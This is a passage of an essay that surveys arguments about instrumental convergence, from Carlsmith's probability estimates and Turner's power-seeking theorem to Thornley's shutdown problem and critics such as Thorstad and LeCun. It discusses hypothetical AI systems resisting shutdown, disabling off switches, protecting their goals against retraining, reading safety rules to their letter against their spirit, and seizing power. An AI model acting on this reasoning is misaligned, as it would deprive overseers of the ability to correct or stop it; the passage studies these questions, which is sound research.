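| 3. It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
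| 4. Some deployed agents do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A reader in 2026 who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his original figures for the others gets roughly 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about how hard it is to prevent power-seeking and whether people would contain it once it began.

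Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence to get from ordinary misalignment to power-seeking. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This misaligned behaviour could do serious harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan the supply better, or stopped engineers from removing it from the grid. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect this kind of power-seeking from systems that might otherwise misbehave only in the milder way.

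His version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's. It covers agents that plan, understand the world well enough to see how power would help them, and already pursue some objective in ways their designers did not intend. He argues that people should by default expect such an agent to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances.

Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. A grid controller could scheme to favour one town but never consider a plan that involves seizing power. Training might produce such systems, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith says this would be great news, but it strikes him as "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring useful plans it could recognise.

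Carlsmith answers the objection that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power by arguing that most people would not devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly because power is hard to get, their rivals are about as capable as they are, and the law punishes many ways of getting it. They also have moral scruples. A system far more capable than everyone around it would find power easier to get, so its restraint would have to come mainly from its values, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee.

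Another objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith points out that the argument relies on power being useful, not on AI resembling humans. A better form of the objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce agents that don't seek power, and might find it fairly easy. This possibility is a large part of why he gives premise 3 a probability of only 40%.

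### A theorem about rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument its best-known mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They investigated whether power-seeking follows from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming that the agent has human instincts.

The agent's world has a finite number of states, each a complete description of its situation at one moment. At every step, the agent takes an action and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents its patience, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward three steps away therefore counts for one-eighth of its full value at γ = 0.5 and about 97% at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted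 reward, and V*(s, γ) is that maximum for an agent starting in state s.

Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They therefore average the best attainable value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The result is the reward per step that the agent can expect to secure from now on, averaged over the goals it might have.

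For example, suppose an agent must choose between two paths. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a hallway, from which the agent must go on to A, B or C and stay there permanently. The rewards of the states are independent random draws from the same distribution, such as a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, since it spends only one step in the hallway. It will choose whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case in four and carrying on is best in the other three. With 100 final states, shutdown would be best in one case in 100.

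Under the definition of power, an agent also has more power in the hallway than after shutdown. An agent that has shut down is stuck with a single reward, which averages 1/2, while an agent in the hallway can still pick the best of three, which averages 3/4. Patience matters here too, because an agent that looked only one step ahead would compare shutdown with the hallway itself and choose shutdown half the time.

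Turner and colleagues do not need the random draws. Any fixed list of four rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on shutdown in six of these arrangements and on A, B or C in the other 18, so carrying on is the better choice in 18 of the 24. When they write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that, for any such list, it holds in at least as many arrangements as it fails in.

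In the proof, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns any arrangement that makes shutdown best into one that makes carrying on best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown is therefore paired with a different one that favours A. Other arrangements favour B or C, so more arrangements favour carrying on than shutdown. The general theorem applies the same idea to larger worlds, in which one set of long-run options contains a relabelled copy of another set. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by the ghosts has only a single "game over" state left, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. A patient agent should therefore stay alive under most reward functions, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

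This result isn't true by definition, because the paper also includes a case in which seeking power is a mistake for most goals. An agent that goes north can still reach three final outcomes, while one that goes north-east can reach only two. Going north gives the agent more power, at 3/4 compared with 2/3. But north-east is the better move two times out of three, because the agent usually wants one of the two outcomes in that direction and going north would be a detour. This problem doesn't arise when each choice permanently rules out the outcomes the other leads to, as is usually true of shutdown.

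The theorem covers optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite world, but the systems developers train are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to carry over to real systems, but wrote that they had not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, loosens the assumption of optimality. Its result covers many ways of making decisions, as long as somebody can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as its goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

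A greater difficulty is that developers do not choose rewards at random. The one-in-four figure describes a set of possible goals, and it would be a forecast about a real product only if the product's goal were drawn at random from that set. A developer who rewards a system for stopping when asked has deliberately chosen an unusual goal. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem supports the modest conclusion that developers have to build in acceptance of shutdown, because most goals would not lead a system to accept it.

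### Agents with random goals

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards arriving step by step. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), an agent moves through a decision tree to a final outcome, and some branches depend on its choices while others depend on chance. He calls a set of probabilities for the outcomes a lottery, for example a 60% chance of X, 20% of Y and 20% of Z. L(t) is the set of all lotteries the agent could bring about from point t by following some plan. The agent has more power when this set is larger.

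Tarsney then asks what an agent would choose if nobody knew its goals. He gives each outcome a random utility, a number that measures how much the agent values it. The random process may not favour any outcome in advance, must leave every range of utilities possible, and must almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and chooses at random if there is a tie. Now suppose it has to choose between points t₁ and t₂:

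- If L(t₂) ⊂ L(t₁), the agent is more likely to choose t₁ than t₂. The symbol ⊂ means that t₁ offers every lottery that t₂ offers and at least one more.
- If L(t₂) ⊂ int L(t₁), the agent chooses t₁ with probability 1. Here "int" stands for the interior of the set, so t₁ extends the agent's options in every direction.

An example with three outcomes shows why the results differ. Suppose that at t₂ the agent can arrange any lottery that gives X, Y and Z at least a 20% chance each, so its favourite can have at most 60%. At t₁ the minimum is 10%, so its favourite can have up to 80%. Whatever the agent wants, it does better at t₁ because it can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

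Suppose instead that t₁ adds only the ability to raise the chance of X to 80%. An agent that wants X will choose t₁. An agent that cares only about Y is indifferent, so it picks either option with equal probability. Across all possible goals, t₁ is still the more likely choice, but it is no longer certain.

Tarsney also compares positions that give control over different things. If relabelling the outcomes would make L(t₂) fit into the interior of L(t₁), a random agent is still more likely to choose t₁. But it might choose t₂ if it happens to care about outcomes that only t₂ lets it influence.

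Several of Omohundro's drives follow from these results with a little idealisation. The only lottery left to a destroyed agent is what happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of options, because the agent can always ignore it. The case for resources is looser, since it assumes that money or computing power helps with every goal. Agents may also take risks to gain power. When t₁ is better in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some small risk of a bad result to get there.

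### When power predicts nothing

Real choices rarely look like this, as Tarsney admits. Most open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. He proves that any measure of power that ranks every pair of positions will sometimes fail to predict what a random agent is more likely to do.

His proof compares two kinds of power, which can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. At t₁ the agent may rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. At t₂ it may raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It gets 1 at t₁, by ruling out the bad outcome, and only 5/6 at t₂. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 1/3 at t₁ and 1/2 at t₂. So nobody can tell which position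 offers an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better in any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and most such agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they would lose a great deal by trying.

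By contrast, an agent in a world of many competing powers can't hope for anything like absolute power, and trying to get more may be risky and rule out things it wants, such as a quiet private life, to use Tarsney's example. People on each side of the dispute can therefore argue about how power will be distributed, as well as about the agent's character. Someone who expects a single AI system to pull far ahead of everybody else has good reason to take instrumental convergence seriously, while someone who expects many evenly matched systems has less reason to.

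An agent can also have power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way, though that is the situation people fear with a misaligned AI.

He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. But he notes that precise probabilities may not matter much, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

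### Do capable agents maximise expected utility?

Tarsney's results assume that agents maximise expected utility. People who defend that assumption usually argue that agents who violate it can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer. Training should remove such weaknesses, so a sufficiently optimised agent ought to behave as if it were maximising some utility function.

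Tarsney uses the assumption but is sceptical of this defence, citing critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Bostrom had already noticed a gap in a similar argument about inconsistent beliefs. An agent loses little by being inconsistent if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or if it refuses to bet. Training removes weaknesses that hurt an agent's performance during training, and these may not include every departure from the theory.

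This doubt applies less to the informal argument, because Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation and assumes only that the agent makes plans and recognises when power would help. The argument is less precise as a result. He lists the loose meaning of words such as "planning" among the most likely ways it could mislead, because a system might plan in a weak sense that doesn't support the prediction.

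### Why not just build an agent that accepts shutdown?

The obvious remedy is to give the agent a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, studies one way to do this. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

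Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot should leave its off switch alone because the human's decision gives it information it needs.

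That reason weakens as the robot grows more confident. If it is 95% sure the plan is good, acting immediately is worth 9. If it also believes the human makes the wrong call 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 8.5, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. It accepts shutdown only while its doubts about its own plan outweigh its doubts about human judgement. The set-up also assumes that the robot wants what the human wants, which is a large part of what developers are trying to achieve.

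Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), considers how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some seemingly reasonable conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so. An agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, while one that prefers to shut down has a reason to get somebody to press it. A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent, but then any small advantage to running or shutting down would give it a preference again. The problem is worse with more patient agents, because they care more about the distant future and so will sacrifice more now to control whether they are still running then.

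Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between futures in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent would prefer doing its job well over the next hour to doing it badly. But it would have no preference between shutting down in an hour and shutting down in a year, even if one of these came with a small added bonus. This violates a standard condition of expected-utility theory, that an agent can rank any two options, so Tarsney's predictions would not apply to it.

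## The charge that the power-seeking worry is overblown

Most critics of the argument agree that power is useful, but they doubt that this is enough to predict what AI systems will do, let alone to expect human extinction. The philosophers among them look for gaps in the reasoning, while the engineers mostly object that real machines are nothing like the agents the argument describes.

### Wanting money without robbing a bank

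David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the claim about disempowering humanity supports the argument for catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the others. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek world domination, and he thinks this is partly because most find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

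Carlsmith attributes people's restraint partly to outside obstacles such as the law. In Thorstad's example, someone could commit a robbery and get away with it, so only their values would restrain them. Both therefore imply that a very capable system's restraint would depend mainly on its values, but they disagree about how likely developers are to produce a system with the right ones.

Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that concern.

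People who expect severe misalignment often cite systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that this happens, but says that no known example comes close to the severity required to support the argument and that many involve very simple systems. That is fair, though the harm a system does also depends on what it controls, and an agent that hoards keys in a video game has no opportunity to hurt anyone.

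*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the related objection that these scenarios give the agent one overriding goal that determines everything else it does. On this view, having many values helps keep intelligence adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate them. But having several values protects people only if one of them is concern for people, so an agent that valued both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that valued only paperclips.

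### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem, which showed that most reward functions favour keeping options open over shutting down.

His first objection is that the theorem concerns shutdown, not conquest. In the argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else, but didn't argue for it at length. Power in their sense is also just the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

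Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, suggests a possible link between avoiding shutdown and conquest in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He writes that an AI system that wants to stay on has a reason to control people or get rid of them, because they could switch it off. This reasoning applies to an agent strong enough to win, but a weaker agent would make its own shutdown more likely by attacking people.

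Thorstad next objects that a small change to the agent's world reverses the result. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large sealed region, which he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move freely among harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave.

In the earlier example, a patient agent could end up in shutdown or in A, B or C, and carrying on was the better choice in three cases out of four. If ten Dreamland states replace shutdown, there are 13 places to end up. The agent's favourite is in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13, so the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown now predicts that most agents will enter Dreamland and stay there.

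A defender who accepts this prediction must also accept that developers could easily contain their agents by offering them a Dreamland. If the defender rejects it, the reason will probably be that a clever agent would see the ten states as much the same and no more attractive than shutdown. But then the theorem depends on counting states when the count is a poor guide to behaviour.

It seems better to give up counting states. An agent that wants to cure cancer would find every state in Dreamland as useless as shutdown, so it would have a reason to avoid both. That reason comes from what the agent wants, not from the number of states. Dreamland is therefore a stronger objection to the theorem than to the informal argument about Russell's coffee robot.

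Thorstad's last objection is that relabelling an agent's rewards doesn't show how the agent will behave. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. If we shuffle those numbers among the states, most arrangements will give another state the highest value, but the agent acts on the values it actually has.

The theorem's defenders could reply that the agent was lucky to get those values and might easily have had others. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but he couldn't easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more ways to assign the numbers that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make it any more likely that he would have become one. Similarly, training doesn't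 assign values at random, and the theorem doesn't address how reliably training produces good ones.

Turner has also complained about how people use his results. In comments on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that these results had not shown that actual trained systems have an incentive to seek power, and that he sometimes fantasised about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. He stood by his later paper with Tadepalli but didn't trust readers to apply it properly.

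### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow grants the argument an assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest.

The number D(W) measures how well W, a complete way the world could turn out, would satisfy Sia. Gallow assumes that there is no reason to expect her to prefer one world to another, that her liking for a world is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it, and that knowing how much she likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the others. She picks the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of D(W) × P(W) over all worlds, where P(W) is the probability of W if she performs that act.

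In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to gather resources and the other is to leave them alone. With n acts, the probability that Sia prefers any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so at least 25% when there are three. Gallow finds only three biases in Sia's choices.

The expected value of an act with uncertain results is an average over many possible worlds, which pulls it towards the middle. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of P(W)². This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. The more certain act is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst. The bias towards acts that leave less to chance can be mild. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three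 acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose prize a or prize b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. There are three possible results: keep and get a, keep and get b, or change and get a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

**Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of ten days and the game ends when she takes one. The first day's prize is her favourite in only one case out of ten, so she will usually wait.

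The bias towards later choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, a Sia who commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

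It isn't clear that any of these biases makes Sia dangerous. Killing everyone might leave a lot to chance, because people would respond unpredictably, and a world without people might offer her fewer decisions to make. Gallow also distinguishes being *more* likely to do something from being likely to do it. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

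Tarsney also gave his agent random goals, yet he found much more support for the thesis. The main reason is that Gallow treats Sia's own conduct as part of the world she cares about. If she likes calculating pi, she may dislike stopping to conquer humanity. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about the outcome, and different routes can lead to the same one. Real training has elements of both models, since developers reward systems for results, such as code that passes its tests, and also penalise some ways of getting them.

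Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires for different outcomes are unrelated is also doubtful. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001, and desires that follow such a pattern make resources more consistently useful. In an online discussion of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow challenged people who object to his probabilities to propose better ones. The challenge is reasonable, but anyone who meets it has to assume something about what AI systems will want.

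### A dollar for a stick of gum

Resources are supposed to promote almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), asks what "promote" means here. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. But more likely than what? Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the comparison has to be with some other action:

Doing A rather than B promotes goal G if, and only if, Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B).

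He illustrates why this matters with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. But this gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless people and poison are his only options.

Almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but it will rarely face that choice, and people could prevent it by giving the agent a moderate budget. Sharadin even mentions a basic income for AI systems. The worrying claim would be that almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, and he thinks this is false for many goals. For someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar is as good as a million dollars.

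Bostrom's example of an agent that kept checking its 32 paperclips suggests that extra resources could make achieving even a modest goal very slightly more certain. A million dollars, for instance, might still help a shopper if the shop had raised its prices. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably extremely weak, and that an agent with a stronger reason to do something else would ignore them.

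A stronger reply is that developers won't build advanced agents for tasks as small as buying gum. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concedes that a coffee-fetching agent has a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives, but its concern is with agents whose goals are much larger in scale and longer-term. An agent that ran a research programme for years could easily find a moderate budget too small.

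However, this reply depends on knowing something about an agent's goals, and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that held without that knowledge. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more general case by comparing agents to drivers, nearly all of whom need fuel wherever they are going. On Sharadin's account, most drivers need a full tank but have no use for an oil field.

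### Would an agent protect its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it does not belong on the list. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable steps towards one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality.

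Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. By then she no longer wants to eat cake, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. Southan and colleagues therefore conclude that she was never irrational about means. They argue that an AI system could also abandon its goals without being instrumentally irrational, but they don't predict that AI systems will do so.

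A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knowingly makes sure she won't get one.

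Another commenter in the discussion expresses the disagreement mathematically. Let sₜ be the state of the world and Vₜ the agent's values at time t, with V₀ its values now. An agent that maximises the sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. An agent that instead maximises the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then. It has no reason to protect its present values, but it does have a reason to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, which would make it useless to its owner.

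The commenter expects developers to build agents that protect their own values, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Rhys Southan replied that this is a strong argument but not an instrumental-convergence one, since it assumes that a superintelligence will resemble humans or present-day AI. Southan seems right, but this is little comfort to a developer, because an agent that could rationally accept retraining might still refuse it.

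### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Engineers who dismiss the worry usually start with the origin of motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans have both. They held that evolution produced this drive, and that machines will have it only if somebody builds it into them.

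LeCun posted the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell replied with a version of his coffee robot that can press a button to disable anyone who might switch it off, and pressing the button is the robot's best policy for fetching coffee.

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more if it behaved unexpectedly. Societies place similar safeguards on people through education and laws.

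Zador and LeCun's article claimed that the dangerous motive wouldn't arise unless somebody built it in. Russell's example shows how it could arise from an innocent goal. LeCun's reply, that competent engineers would prevent this, is a different claim. It may be true, but that depends on how good the safeguards are.

Bengio, who had pressed LeCun to answer Russell in that exchange, explained in 2024 why he doubts the safeguards. Suppose a developer gives an AI system a goal G and a safety rule S, both written in ordinary language. If the system can easily achieve G while obeying S on every reasonable reading, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it will likely find a reading of S that follows the letter of the rule but violates its spirit. Companies' lawyers do this with laws, and governments keep patching them in response. Bengio doubts that people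 would get many chances to patch the rules for a superintelligence.

LeCun was still unworried in October 2026. He told Fortune that the agents in recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed containment (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports*). Russell could agree with the quoted words, because the coffee robot also does exactly what its owner asked.

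LeCun's company, AMI Labs, develops world models, which predict the results of actions so that a machine can plan. A machine that plans towards an objective is closer to Russell's robot than a chatbot is, so LeCun's approach would depend heavily on the safeguards he has in mind.

### Models that understand what people mean

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues quote the remark in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) and observe that such scepticism gets wide media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a system that understands human values perfectly but doesn't share them, so Mitchell needs a reason to think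 such a system is unlikely.

Language models may be less prone to seek power because they learn largely by imitating human writing. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that this gives them roughly human goals as well as human-like reasoning. They don't appear to maximise anything, and it is hard to imagine one using up the world's resources to recount a pile of paperclips.

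Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad tried this scenario on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that one aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. It also refused to collect keys and ignore the chests.

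These answers are evidence that the model understood the instruction, but they aren't good evidence of what it would do, because a model can give the right answer about a hypothetical case and behave differently when it has a task to finish. Thorstad's question also drew attention to the terrible option, whereas an agent hours into a difficult job might come across a harmful shortcut when nobody is asking about it. And Russell's scenario doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone, since it could know that an action is wrong and still take it.

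The claim about understanding weakens one old version of the worry, in which a machine takes a careless instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. A developer today can write "cure cancer without hurting anyone" and expect the model to know what that covers. The problem Bengio describes is whether the model will follow that instruction under pressure.

The argument from imitation also has a limit, which AI Frontiers acknowledges. Reasoning models go through a second phase of training, which rewards them for reaching correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a similar way, without imitating people, and found strategies that human players considered alien. This kind of training could push models back towards the behaviour the older arguments predicted, and developers have relied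 on it much more since 2025.

The legal scholar Peter Salib, one of the essay's co-authors, also doubts that AI systems would rush to improve themselves. An AI system that built a more capable successor couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals, so it would face the same danger people face now. This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement would be automatic, but it depends on the system wanting to protect its goals, and Southan and colleagues question that drive.

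Human-like goals would not make AI systems safe either. People have human goals and still fight wars over resources, and according to the essay, AI systems and people could come into conflict in the same way.

### A tool that people can control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to thinking of AI as a separate species. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and describes it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

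Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on how slowly organisations adopt technology when mistakes have serious consequences. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had been predicting sepsis partly from the treatment. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

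They apply similar reasoning to the paperclip maximiser. Organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If somebody asked a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. A system with no common sense would therefore never get near serious power.

This answers the worry about stupid literalism well, but it answers the worry about capable agents less well. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent, which cooperates only while cooperation serves its goal, would pass every early test. Organisations also apply these checks when they adopt a product. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the Hugging Face break-in began during testing, and a cautious hospital cannot slow down what AI companies do with their own models.

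*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, though for nearly the opposite reason. If AI is abnormal, Western countries cannot risk slowing down their defences while their adversaries speed up.

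Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025 to clear up misreadings, and are expanding the essay into a book for 2027. In May 2026, they and three colleagues published *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which examines that claim and stresses the importance of independent evaluation. Such evaluation would help to establish agents' capabilities, but not how they would use power.

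### How many experts know the argument

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", but more than three-quarters still agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned participants tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety.

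Many of the experts surveyed had apparently never heard of the argument by name, so an expert's dismissal may not be a considered rejection of it. The survey can't show that the argument is right, or that hearing it would change their minds. Thorstad, Gallow and Sharadin know the argument very well and still reject it. The survey also has limits. Some participants may have known the idea without the term, people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about the idea, and a sample of 111 may not represent the field.

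Thorstad and Bengio also disagree about who has to prove what. Thorstad notes that governments have begun to act on fears of an AI catastrophe. He thinks this much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and he hasn't found one. Bengio thinks that, with so much at stake, people need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. Carlsmith could accept that and keep his original estimate of 5%, because he never presented it as establishing the danger. By Price's standard, 5% is far too high to ignore.

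## The case for open access and continued scaling

Many opponents of restraint think it would deprive people of a great deal even if the danger were real. They defend two claims: that people are better off when developers publish the weights of capable AI models, and that people are better off when AI improves quickly. Neither claim implies the other, and several of the best-known people and companies in the debate accept only one.

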